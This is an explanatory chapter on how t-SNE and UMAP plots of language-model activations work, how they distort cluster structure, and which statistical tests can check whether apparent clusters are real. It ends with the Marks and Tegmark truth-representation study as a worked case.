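t-SNE is short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, a method that van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008). It first converts distances between activations into probabilities. The probability that activation $x_i$ would pick $x_j$ as its neighbour is

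$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

For example, six activations might form two clusters of three, with a squared distance of 1 between activations in the same cluster and 9 between activations in different clusters. With $\sigma_i = 1$, each activation's neighbour probability is 48.7% for each of the other two activations in its cluster and 0.9% for each of the three in the other cluster.

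The width $\sigma_i$ controls how far a point's neighbourhood reaches. t-SNE chooses it separately for each point to match a perplexity that the user sets:

$$\mathrm{Perp}_i = 2^{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

Perplexity is roughly a point's effective number of neighbours. In the example it is 2.3, slightly more than the two other points in the cluster. Typical settings are between 5 and 50. Giving every point the same perplexity requires a small $\sigma_i$ where activations are dense and a large one where they are sparse.

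t-SNE then combines the two directions into one value per pair, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of points. For the positions $y_i$ in the plane, it uses a different formula:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

The formula changes because a plane has too little room. If points fill a ten-dimensional ball evenly, only 0.1% of them lie within half the radius of the centre, compared with 25% in a flat disc. A plot that kept the short distances accurate would not have room for all the points at moderate distances, and they would crowd into the middle. The new formula has a heavier tail than a Gaussian curve, which lets these points spread out. For similarity to fall from 0.5 to 0.01, the distance $d$ must grow from 0.83 to 2.15 with the Gaussian $e^{-d^2}$, but from 1 to 9.95 with $(1+d^2)^{-1}$. Wide gaps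 between clusters are therefore partly a product of the formula.

The last step is to move the points until the two sets of values match as well as possible, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert Q) = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Each pair's term in the loss is multiplied by $p_{ij}$, so separating two near neighbours increases the loss a lot. Placing two distant activations side by side adds little, because their $p_{ij}$ is almost zero. In effect, two points attract each other when $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$ and repel each other when it is smaller.

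At the start, t-SNE multiplies every $p_{ij}$ by a constant, a technique called early exaggeration. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for the first 50 steps. The widely used 2014 implementation, which Linderman and Steinerberger analysed in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (2017), uses a factor of 12 for the first 250 steps. The stronger attraction pulls neighbours into tight clumps with empty space between them, so the clumps can move past one another. The factor then returns to 1 and the clumps expand.

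### How UMAP differs

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) also works from near neighbours. As McInnes, Healy and Melville describe it in *UMAP* (2018), the method begins by linking each activation to its $k$ nearest neighbours, with weights

$$w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $d$ is the chosen distance and $\rho_i$ is the distance from $x_i$ to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. UMAP sets $\sigma_i$ so that a point's weights add up to $\log_2 k$, which is 4 when $k$ is 16. If the link from A to B has weight 0.8 and the link from B to A has weight 0.5, the combined weight is $0.8 + 0.5 - 0.8\times0.5 = 0.9$.

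UMAP then arranges this graph in the plane. Each time it pulls a linked pair of points together, it also pushes one of the two away from a few points picked at random. Sampling the repulsion saves a lot of time because it avoids the sum over all pairs in t-SNE's formula for $q_{ij}$.

According to de Bodt and colleagues, the most important practical difference is UMAP's stronger attraction, which makes its clusters more compact. In the Wikipedia plots, UMAP separated the broad topics more clearly, while t-SNE brought out smaller groups, such as individual countries. *Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025) cites earlier work showing that different amounts of exaggeration in t-SNE produce a range of plots, including ones like UMAP's. The tightness of a cluster therefore depends on the method as well as the data.

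### Settings, starting positions and random seeds

Van der Maaten and Hinton first reduced their data to 30 dimensions with PCA, to save time and remove some noise. This is still common, but it can discard a lot of variance, so the number of components belongs in the caption. The main settings after that are these:

| Setting | What it controls | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (t-SNE) | Effective number of neighbours per point | Groups can appear, merge or move as it changes |
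| Number of neighbours (UMAP) | Size of the neighbourhoods in the graph | Low values turn random variation into fine structure, and high values average out small groups |
| Minimum distance (UMAP) | How tightly points can pack together | Low values make dense blobs that look like strong clusters |
| Distance metric | Which activations count as neighbours | Euclidean distance depends on vector length, while cosine distance ignores it |

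The squared Euclidean distance between two activations of length 1 is $2(1-\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Scaling all activations to length 1 is therefore one way to make a t-SNE plot depend only on the angles between them.

Starting positions affect the final plot because both methods can settle into many different arrangements. Linderman and Steinerberger ran standard t-SNE on points along a straight line in three dimensions. The random start left the line tangled, and later steps could not untangle it. Coda and colleagues point out that the relative positions of clusters are meaningless after a random start. They also warn that t-SNE can form false clusters in weakly clustered data if early exaggeration runs for too long. Starting from a PCA plot only partly improves the overall arrangement.

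UMAP usually starts from a layout calculated from its graph, though later steps still involve randomness. McInnes and colleagues tested its stability on a million cells by plotting samples of them and aligning each plot with the plot of the full data. UMAP's sample plots matched its full plot more closely than t-SNE's did, even when the samples held 5% of the cells. But plots from different runs can agree and still share an error. Getting the same plot again with a fixed random seed is even weaker evidence, because the software is only repeating one arrangement.

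Small samples are a particular problem for UMAP. McInnes and colleagues write that it can find structure in noise, much as people see constellations in the stars, and they advise care with fewer than 500 points. The course exercise, with 20 to 30 puns and as many other sentences, would fall far below that. For so few texts, a PCA plot or a table of distances is probably a better choice.

It makes sense to draw the plot at several perplexities or numbers of neighbours, with several seeds for each setting, and to report the whole range of results. De Bodt and colleagues also recommend equal scales on both axes and no tick marks, since the units mean nothing. Drawing the points in random order keeps one group from covering another.

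### What a reader can take from the plot

These plots are most reliable for local structure, but they preserve even that incompletely. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023), Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest in the plot. The average Jaccard distance between the two sets was consistently above 0.7, which means they shared fewer than 14 of the 30 cells on average. An activation's nearest point in the plot may therefore not be its nearest neighbour in the model.

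Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, tested t-SNE and UMAP plots of three of these single-cell datasets. Fewer than 40% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the full data were also among its ten nearest in the plot, but a cell's neighbours in the plot predicted its type with over 90% accuracy. The plots often replaced a close neighbour with another cell of the same type. If activations behave similarly, it is safer to say that a region of the plot contains mostly questions about geography than that two particular questions have similar activations.

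The size of a cluster in the plot is a poor guide to how spread out its activations are. Suppose two clusters have the same shape and number of points and are far apart, but distances in one are ten times larger. Its widths $\sigma_i$ will also be about ten times larger, so the neighbour probabilities within the two clusters are the same and t-SNE draws them at about the same size. This also removes most real differences in density. The article *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists lost variation in density among the known faults of t-SNE and UMAP, along with false trajectories and exaggerated differences between clusters.

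Distances between clusters are also unreliable. Coda and colleagues generated ten clusters in ten dimensions, with every pair of centres equally far apart. Ten points cannot all be equally far apart on a plane, and t-SNE put some clusters in a ring around the others. A reader who did not know how the data were made might have concluded that the middle clusters had something in common with all the rest.

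### Strong and weak clusters with the same plot

Even clearly separated islands in a plot don't show how well separated the activations are. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2026) prove this in the ICLR paper *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. Their central observation is that adding the same number to every squared distance doesn't change t-SNE's neighbour probabilities.

In the example with six activations, add 100 to every squared distance. The distances within clusters go from 1 to 101 and those between clusters from 9 to 109, all squared. The ratio of the unsquared distances falls from 3 to about 1.04. But every term in the formula for $p_{j|i}$ has gained the same factor:

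$$\frac{e^{-(1+100)/2\sigma^2}}{2e^{-(1+100)/2\sigma^2}+3e^{-(9+100)/2\sigma^2}} = \frac{e^{-1/2\sigma^2}}{2e^{-1/2\sigma^2}+3e^{-9/2\sigma^2}}$$

The factor $e^{-100/2\sigma^2}$ cancels. With $\sigma = 1$, the probabilities are still 48.7% and 0.9% and the perplexity is 2.3, so t-SNE's optimisation problem is unchanged. However, the silhouette score falls from 0.67 to 0.04. This score compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, on a scale from −1 to 1.

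Real vectors can have such distances. If each activation gets its own extra coordinate, equal to $\sqrt{50}$ for that activation and 0 for all the others, then any two activations differ in two of the new coordinates, which adds 50 + 50 to their squared distance. Random noise has nearly the same effect in high dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.11 in each coordinate adds about 100 to every squared distance, give or take about 2.

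The general theorem applies to any dataset divided into clusters with a well-defined silhouette score. For any fraction $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, such a dataset has an "impostor" whose silhouette score is $\epsilon$ times the original and for which t-SNE has exactly the same possible final plots at every perplexity. In an extreme case with two equal clusters, the plot can have a perfect score of 1 while the data have any score between 0 and 1. Bergam and colleagues proved similar results for two other measures of cluster strength. They also built an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and the two t-SNE plots looked almost identical. If PCA is applied first, the possible plots no longer match exactly, but in their tests datasets with very different cluster strengths still gave similar plots.

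The same mechanism makes t-SNE unstable. Shrinking a dataset and then adding a constant to its squared distances can make all the distances as close to equal as we like without changing the plot. Any plot t-SNE can produce could therefore have come from almost equidistant points, and any two such plots with the same number of points could have come from datasets with almost identical distances. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this by changing the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by no more than 1%, which produced strikingly different plots.

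These changes were deliberate, so the result doesn't mean that every small error will rearrange a plot. An impostor also keeps some of the original structure. In the six-point example, cluster mates are still each other's nearest neighbours, and the original coordinates are still there, so a linear probe could separate the clusters perfectly, as could a model that used the right direction. The plot correctly shows that the groups differ, but not whether that difference is a large or small part of the distance between activations.

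t-SNE can usefully remove the effect of unrelated variation in the activations if that variation adds about the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues drew samples from two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions rose, the distances between samples became nearly equal, but the t-SNE plots still showed two clusters. The researchers acknowledge this possible benefit and cite earlier work on it.

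### One point at the mean, and points far away

t-SNE can also hide clusters that are there. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated clearly. They then added a single point at the mean of the data, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot. A PCA plot hardly changed. The same thing happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

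The added point distorts the plot so much because it becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. The average squared distance from the mean to the data is half the average squared distance between two points drawn at random. Suppose two large, equal clusters have squared distances of 101 within and 109 between. The average is about 105, so the mean is at a squared distance of about 52.5 from each point, much closer than any cluster mate. With 200 points per cluster and a perplexity of 30, just over half of each point's neighbour probability goes to the mean, which pulls both clusters towards the same place. In the original version, the squared distances are 1 and 9, so the mean is at 2.5 and cluster mates are still closer.

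The researchers proved that, at a perplexity of 1, adding a dataset's mean to the data can remove all evidence of clusters from a t-SNE plot. One dataset with a silhouette score of 0.42 and another with no clusters have the same possible t-SNE plots once each contains its mean. People who plot activations sometimes want to mark the average activation, but adding it to the data before running t-SNE could hide the clusters it was meant to help explain.

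Distant points cause the opposite problem, because t-SNE can draw them too close to the rest. An activation's neighbour probabilities must add up to 1 however far it is from the others, so t-SNE has to place it near something. Bergam and colleagues measured an outlier by the width of the empty gap between it and the rest, divided by the diameter of the rest or by 1, whichever is larger. They proved that for large datasets this ratio can't exceed about 3.27 in any final t-SNE plot, even if it is a million in the data. In practice it was seldom above 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 credit-card transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraud apart, while t-SNE mixed it with the ordinary transactions.

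The researchers also tested both effects on language data. They used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to turn 2,225 BBC news articles on business, entertainment, politics, sport and technology into vectors of 1,024 numbers. They then created harmful points to connect articles on different topics, making each one by averaging the centre of a large cluster with ten random articles. Adding 220 of these points, about 10% of the data, could halve the silhouette score of the five topics in the t-SNE plot. Adding 1,100 distant outliers, about 50% of the data, did not damage the topic clusters, because t-SNE absorbed the outliers into the plot.

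UMAP has some of the same weaknesses, though the evidence comes from experiments rather than proofs:

| Test | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor with weaker clusters | Same possible plots | Similar clusters in different positions |
| Small changes to equidistant points | Very different plots | Very different plots |
| One added point at the mean | Can destroy the clusters | Weaker effect, though several points can change the clusters' shapes |
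| Distant outliers | Often at the edges of clusters | More often inside clusters |

The first result holds only approximately for UMAP, as the formula for its weights shows. Suppose an activation has neighbours at squared distances of 1, 4 and 9. Their distances beyond the nearest neighbour are 0, 1 and 2. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes these to 0, 0.15 and 0.39. UMAP adjusts $\sigma_i$ for the smaller scale, but the third neighbour is now 2.6 times as far beyond the nearest as the second is, instead of twice as far. The order of the neighbours stays the same, but their weights change slightly.

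### Separate panels or one plot for all layers

Many figures use a separate t-SNE plot for each layer, often to show clusters forming with depth. Multiplying all distances by a constant has no effect on t-SNE, because the kernel width $\sigma_i$ grows in proportion. If activations become a hundred times longer between two layers and nothing else changes, the two plots can be identical. They can also be identical if squared distances within and between clusters are 101 and 109 at layer 10 but 1 and 9 at layer 20, even though the silhouette score rises from 0.04 to 0.67. Similar plots across layers are therefore not evidence that separation has stayed the same.

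Panels can also differ when the activations have barely changed, because each run produced a different arrangement. Using the same texts and settings, and starting each layer from the previous layer's final positions, should reduce this. Rotating the panels into alignment removes some of the remaining differences. But when positions are reused, they partly reflect the starting layout, so the gaps still can't serve as measurements.

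Plotting all layers together creates a different problem. Suppose 100 texts pass through 32 layers, giving 3,200 activations at the final token. If each layer changes an activation by less than the typical distance between texts, most of the activation's nearest neighbours will come from the same text at nearby layers, and the plot will tend to show 100 strands, one per text. If each layer moves all the texts' activations a long way in the same direction, the nearest neighbours will come from the same layer, and the plot will tend to show 32 clusters, one per layer.

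If the plot changes from strands to islands partway through the network, the steps between layers may have become larger than the distances between texts. The change does not necessarily mark a boundary between stages. Scaling the vectors to length 1 can leave the islands in place, because it doesn't remove a shift in direction that all texts share. UMAP can also break up a continuous path. When Chari and Pachter applied it to a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, the sheet split into separate islands with some numbers of neighbours.

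If an analyst forgets to remove the first token, which has massive activations, a PCA plot will usually show it far from everything else, whereas t-SNE may place it among ordinary tokens. UMAP doesn't always pull outliers in, as Ning and colleagues' stretched plots showed, so a distant point in a UMAP plot may or may not be far from the others in the model's representations.

### The dispute over whether to draw these plots

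Chari and Pachter argue that biologists should stop relying on such plots, even for exploring data, partly because the plots distort distances. They calculate that keeping all pairwise distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. When they ranked cell types by distance, the rankings from t-SNE and UMAP had correlations of 0.4 or lower with those from the full data. Groups of equidistant cells looked equally scattered in the plot whether the cells were actually close together or far apart.

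Chari and Pachter's best-known demonstration is a plot in the shape of an elephant. They trained a neural network to arrange cells in any outline they chose while preserving some of the distances. The elephant preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They concluded that the shapes in ordinary plots are arbitrary.

Lause and colleagues reproduced those scores but disagreed about what they meant. Both measures reward accurate distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. When the team predicted each cell's type from its neighbours in the plot, the predictions were over 90% accurate for t-SNE and UMAP, and below 62% for the elephant and two-dimensional PCA. The cell-type labels had originally come from clustering, which might have favoured methods that show clusters, so the team repeated the test on simulated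 data with known types and got the same result. This seems a convincing answer to the elephant comparison, though Lause and colleagues did not address the rest of Chari and Pachter's paper.

Lause and colleagues also found much higher silhouette scores in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the full data. They suggest that distances in the full space are a poor guide because high-dimensional noise makes them all similar. Bergam and colleagues' theorem is a reason for caution, since t-SNE can raise the score of a weakly separated dataset just as easily. Both may be right. For activations, how far to trust the higher score depends on whether the variation that t-SNE ignores is noise or something the model uses, which can't be determined from the plot.

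Some proofs also support t-SNE. Linderman and Steinerberger showed that early exaggeration shrinks each well-separated cluster towards a small ball, but their proof did not rule out clusters overlapping. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that under stricter conditions t-SNE separates all the clusters with high probability. Distances within each cluster must be close to a single value, distances between clusters must be somewhat larger, and no cluster can be too small.

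The required separation is small. For spherical Gaussian clusters in $d$ dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, the centres need to be about $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 4,096 dimensions that is 8, while a typical point is 64 from its cluster's centre. The proofs show that data with such clusters will give a clustered plot, but they don't rule out getting one from other data. Bergam and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Zhirong Yang and colleagues, which found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show. Those datasets did not meet Arora and colleagues' conditions.

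The 2025 review by de Bodt and colleagues supports using the plots to find hypotheses. Its 21 authors include McInnes and Kobak, so it is a defence by people who develop and use these methods, but it gives examples of what the plots have helped to find. A group of retracted papers stood out in a plot of scientific abstracts, and plots have also exposed duplicated samples and wrong labels. Similar checks seem useful for activations, where an unexpected isolated cluster might be a set of prompts with a formatting error.

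Chari and Pachter, Lause and colleagues, and the review all advise against using the two-dimensional coordinates for further calculations. Such calculations can easily mislead, as the Wikipedia plots show. De Bodt and colleagues chose the colours by running a clustering algorithm on the UMAP plot, and a language model then named the clusters. The colours match the islands because they were computed from the plot itself, and the review warns readers to treat them only as annotation.

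## Testing whether the clusters in a plot are real

A plot with coloured clusters can suggest three separate claims: that the activations form groups in the full space, that the groups match the property used for the colours, and that this property, rather than something correlated with it, explains the grouping. Any of these can be false even if the plot looks convincing. In the exercise with puns, the two colours might sit at opposite ends of one continuous cloud. The activations might form clear groups by topic rather than humour. Or the puns might form a separate group because they are shorter.

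It makes sense to test the claims in this order:

| Claim | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The activations form groups | Measure separation in the full space and compare it with null data | What the members of a group have in common |
| The groups match the label | Shuffle the labels, then check on held-out data | Whether something correlated with the label explains the match |
| The label explains the split | Use matched pairs, new templates and new topics | Correlated properties that nobody varied |

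A property can vary smoothly along a direction without producing clusters, so the investigation can continue even if there are no groups. If the clusters pass all of these tests, it still takes an intervention such as patching to show that the model uses the grouping.

### Measuring separation in the full space

These measurements need a grouping, which can come from the labels or from a clustering algorithm. A common algorithm is k-means, which divides points into $k$ clusters so that the points lie as close as possible to their cluster's average. The algorithm should run on the activations, not on the plotted coordinates.

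The silhouette score of activation $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

where $a_i$ is its average distance to the rest of its own group and $b_i$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. If these distances are 1 and 3, the score is 0.67. The score for the whole grouping is the average over all activations. It has to come from the full space because, as Bergam and colleagues proved, t-SNE can exaggerate clusters.

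A low silhouette score in the full space is harder to interpret, because well-separated groups can also score low. Suppose two groups in 4,096 dimensions have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, and their centres are 9 apart. A cut halfway between the centres would misplace only about three activations in a million. But typical distances are 90.5 within a group and 91.0 between groups, so the silhouette score is about 0.005.

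Neighbour purity is less sensitive to this problem. It is the share of each activation's nearest neighbours, say the nearest 15, that share its label. Its baseline depends on how common the label is. If 90% of the activations are labelled blue, a blue activation has about 90% purity by chance. Tokens from the same text shouldn't count as neighbours, because they would raise the purity of any label that is constant within a text.

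van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, apply a similar idea to the graph of neighbours that t-SNE or UMAP builds before placing any points. An activation's precision is the share of its total link weight that goes to activations with the same label. Recall measures how many activations with that label it connects to. A strict version counts every one without a direct link as missed, while a lenient version counts only those that no chain of same-label links can reach.

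They tested these measures on three well-separated clusters of 50 points. At a perplexity of 2, precision was perfect but recall was very low, and t-SNE broke each cluster into fragments. Lenient recall reached 1 at a perplexity of 5 and strict recall reached 1 at 68, so low recall at a small perplexity may only mean that the neighbourhoods are too small. At a perplexity of 149, precision had fallen to 0.37 because most of the link weight joined different clusters.

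The two measures also help locate errors. In one UMAP plot of 19,029 nerve-fibre paths in the brain, a class appeared in two pieces with another class between them. Its recall was very high, so the graph had connected the two pieces, and the split must have arisen when UMAP placed the points. A second run with the same settings kept the class whole. Van der Hoorn and colleagues point out that a silhouette score calculated from the plot would show that one run was better, but not whether the split was an artefact.

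### Null data, SigClust and the gap statistic

A clustering algorithm will divide a cloud with no groups in it if asked to. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, calculated how good such a division looks. Their measure is the cluster index, the variation within two clusters divided by the total variation, so lower values mean stronger clusters. For a single Gaussian cloud, the best possible split gives

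$$\mathrm{CI} = 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\,\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the variance along the first principal component and the sum is the total variance. If the cloud varies in only one direction, cutting it in half removes 64% of the variance even though it has no groups. If the first component explains 20% of the variance, the cut removes 13%.

Null data should have the same variance as the real activations in each direction. One way to make it is to run PCA on the activations, draw new values for each component from a Gaussian with the same variance, and convert the results back to the original coordinates. Shuffling each original coordinate separately is easier, but it destroys the correlations between coordinates, so the real activations could appear more clustered than the null data merely because they are correlated. It is worth putting the null data through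 the entire procedure, including any t-SNE plot. If the null plot also has islands, the islands in the real plot are weak evidence of clusters.

SigClust (Statistical Significance of Clustering) turns this comparison into a formal test. It calculates the cluster index of the real data, estimates the variance along each principal component, and simulates many Gaussian datasets with those variances. It then runs k-means with two clusters on each simulated dataset to get its cluster index. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets with an index at least as low as the real one.

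The difficult step is estimating the variances when there are fewer activations than dimensions. Suppose 200 activations come from one Gaussian cloud in 4,096 dimensions, with a variance of 1,000 in one direction and 1 in every other. The formula gives an index of about 0.87. But in a sample of 200, all the background variance falls in 199 directions, and the original version of SigClust then added the background again in the remaining directions. This raises the expected index of the null data to about 0.93, so a cloud with no groups and an index of 0.87 looks strongly clustered. Huang and colleagues corrected the largest errors by combining two estimates that fail in different situations. Collecting more activations than there are dimensions avoids much of the problem, as does first reducing the number of dimensions with a PCA fitted to other texts.

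A significant result means the data don't fit a single Gaussian, which is weaker than showing that they form clusters. If activations lie evenly around a circle, as those for months and weekdays roughly do, cutting the circle in half gives an index of 0.60. A Gaussian with the same covariance gives 0.68, so with enough data SigClust would give a significant result for a ring with no gaps. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) proposes comparing the data with a distribution that has one peak but needn't be Gaussian. SigClust can also miss groups. According to *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023), the conventional version failed to validate a split between a few outliers and the rest of the data, the pattern that massive activations tend to produce.

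The gap statistic, which Robert Tibshirani, Guenther Walther and Trevor Hastie introduced in 2001, helps to choose the number of clusters. Let $W_k$ be the sum of squared distances from the points to their cluster averages when there are $k$ clusters. Then

$$\mathrm{Gap}(k) = \mathbb{E}^*[\log W_k] - \log W_k$$

where $\mathbb{E}^*$ is the average over null datasets, usually points spread evenly over a box that covers the data. The method picks the smallest $k$ for which $\mathrm{Gap}(k)$ is at least $\mathrm{Gap}(k+1)$ minus an allowance for simulation error. In one dimension, splitting evenly spread points in two divides $W$ by 4, so $\log W$ falls by 1.39. For two clusters with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 10 apart, $W$ falls by a factor of 26 and $\log W$ by 3.26. The gap therefore rises by 1.87 from one cluster to two. Unlike the silhouette score, the gap statistic can also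 return the answer that there is only one cluster.

The whole analysis needs to be repeated with different random seeds, settings and subsamples that keep or drop whole texts. A simple measure of agreement between two runs is the share of activation pairs that are either in the same cluster in both runs or in different clusters in both. But a stable division can still be arbitrary. If a single cloud is much longer in one direction than in any other, k-means will cut it across the middle almost every time.

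### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test checks whether a label matches the structure better than chance. It calculates a score for the real labels, such as neighbour purity, then randomly shuffles the labels many times and recalculates the score each time. If $b$ of $B$ shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$. For example, if 4 of 999 shuffles score at least as high, the p-value is 0.005.

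The test must shuffle labels in a way that matches how the data were collected. If 10 documents supply 5,000 tokens and each document has one label, the test must shuffle labels between whole documents, not individual tokens. With five documents per label, there are 252 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the names of the two labels doesn't change a silhouette score, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008, however many tokens there are. For matched pairs, the test should swap labels only within each pair.

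Testing every layer also makes false positives more likely. With 32 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 81%, though the exact figure will differ because layers aren't independent. Whether or not the tests are independent, the researcher can correct for this by recording the highest score at any layer for each shuffle and comparing the real data's highest score with those. With enough activations, even a silhouette score of 0.005 can be highly significant, so a low p-value doesn't mean that the separation is large.

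### Finding and testing a split on the same data

Circular analysis, or double dipping, means using the same data to find a pattern and to test it. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues drew attention to it in neuroscience in 2009. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of neurons whose average response doesn't change after a manipulation. When researchers split the neurons by their activity before the manipulation, the quiet ones appear to have become more active and the active ones less so. Noise alone can produce this pattern, because neurons that happened to be quiet in the first measurement will tend to be closer to average in the second.

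The same thing can happen with activations that contain nothing but noise. Take 200 random points in 4,096 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, and label half of them "true" at random. In any coordinate, the difference between the two group averages has a variance of 1/100 + 1/100. Over all the coordinates, its typical length is

$$\sqrt{4096 \times \tfrac{2}{100}} \approx 9.05$$

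When we project every point onto the line between the two groups' averages, the groups are 9 standard deviations apart, because the spread within each group is still about 1 along that line. A histogram would show two peaks with nothing between them.

The direction is built from 4,096 small chance differences, none of which recur in new data. If we project 200 held-out points onto the same line, the difference between the two groups' averages will be about 0, give or take 0.14, and a cut in the middle will classify half of the points correctly. With only 25 points per group, as in the pun exercise, the false gap grows to 18 standard deviations. Reducing it to 1 would take 8,192 points per group.

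Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which makes the false gap smaller. For a direction found by subtracting averages, a rough correction replaces 4,096 with the participation ratio, the effective number of directions described in the section on PCA. With the typical value of 117 that Song and colleagues found in later layers, the gap for 200 points is about 1.5 standard deviations. Probes that can use directions with little variance can still find false separation. A linear probe can perfectly separate 200 points in 4,096 dimensions under any labelling, unless some points coincide or line up in special ways.

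PCA doesn't use the labels, so its axes can't fit them in this way, but a researcher can still fit the plot to the labels by picking the best-looking panel. The first 10 components form 45 pairs, which makes 1,440 possible panels over 32 layers. The researcher should choose the panel using one set of texts and make the published plot from another.

Held-out data don't solve the problem when the groups come from a clustering algorithm. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) explains why. Suppose we cut one-dimensional noise at zero and call the halves clusters. To compare the clusters in held-out data, we have to assign each new point to one of them by its value. The averages of the new halves will again be about 1.6 standard deviations apart, and an ordinary test will again find a difference. In the random-label example, by contrast, the held-out labels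 don't depend on the activations.

An ordinary test calculates how often noise would produce a distance between cluster averages as large as the observed one. Gao and colleagues' solution, called selective inference, counts only datasets in which the algorithm would have found the same clusters. They work out which datasets qualify by moving two clusters together or apart and checking when the algorithm still finds them. In one example, the averages were 4 apart and the algorithm found the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more, so the test calculated how often a distance already above 2.8 would reach 4. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, extended the method to k-means. Both versions test whether the cluster averages differ. The basic model in the earlier paper assumes equal, independent noise in every coordinate, which poorly describes activations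 with correlated or very large coordinates.

### Ruling out properties that go along with the label

A split can pass all the tests above and still reflect text length, a template, a topic or the last token. The easiest check is to predict the label from these alone. If length predicts it with 85% accuracy, a probe that reaches 88% is weak evidence that the split reflects the label itself. A permutation test can also shuffle labels only among texts with the same topic and last token, so that differences in either can't affect the result.

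Matched pairs are better because they differ only in the property of interest. New templates and topics then test whether a direction found on one set of pairs works elsewhere. A control can still use the wrong contrast. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, compared two ways of finding a direction for correct answers. The first subtracted the activation for a question without an answer from the activation for the same question with a correct answer. This gave the more consistent direction, but that direction was worse at picking the right answer at the depths chosen for the comparison. It mostly captured whether an answer was present. The second subtracted the activations for wrong answers instead, which removed that component.

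Pooling several datasets can also hide the property of interest. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), activations formed distinct clusters by task, and the difference between correct and incorrect answers was secondary. A plot of the pooled data would show strong, reproducible clusters unrelated to correctness.

### A case from plot to intervention: true and false statements

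Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, applied most of these tests to one grouping. They asked whether LLaMA-2 models represented the truth of simple statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine". Each dataset had a fixed template and topic. For the false statements, they chose countries in proportion to how often each appeared in the true ones, so ending in "China" didn't make a statement more likely to be false.

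They used patching to choose the full stop as the position to study, then ran PCA on the activations there. In the 13-billion-parameter model they used layer 15. True and false statements separated in the first two components. They separated quickly in the early-middle layers, but later if they joined two claims with "and". When they ran PCA on the last word instead, the main components sometimes grouped statements by that word, so that true and false statements ending in "China" fell into the same cluster.

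Adding negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", complicated the pattern. In early layers, the direction from false to true for negated statements was opposite to that for plain statements. The two directions were perpendicular around layer 12 and aligned in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents both truth and whether the city and country are closely associated.

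A small calculation shows how this could work. Give each activation two coordinates, one for truth and one for association, and let $c$ be the strength of association relative to truth. A true plain statement is at $(1, c)$ and a false one at $(-1, -c)$. A true negated statement is at $(1, -c)$, because Paris and Australia aren't associated, and a false one is at $(-1, c)$. The cosine between the two axes of separation is

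$$\frac{1-c^2}{1+c^2}$$

which is −0.6 when $c$ is 2, 0 when it is 1 and 0.6 when it is 0.5. The axes can rotate from opposite to aligned simply because association fades relative to truth. Training on both kinds of statement cancels the association and leaves only truth, which fits the finding that probes trained on statements and their opposites transferred better.

In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their opposites were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. To test whether the models were merely representing how probable a text was, the researchers also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings of non-factual text. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets in which true statements tend to be improbable, so probability alone couldn't explain the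 results.

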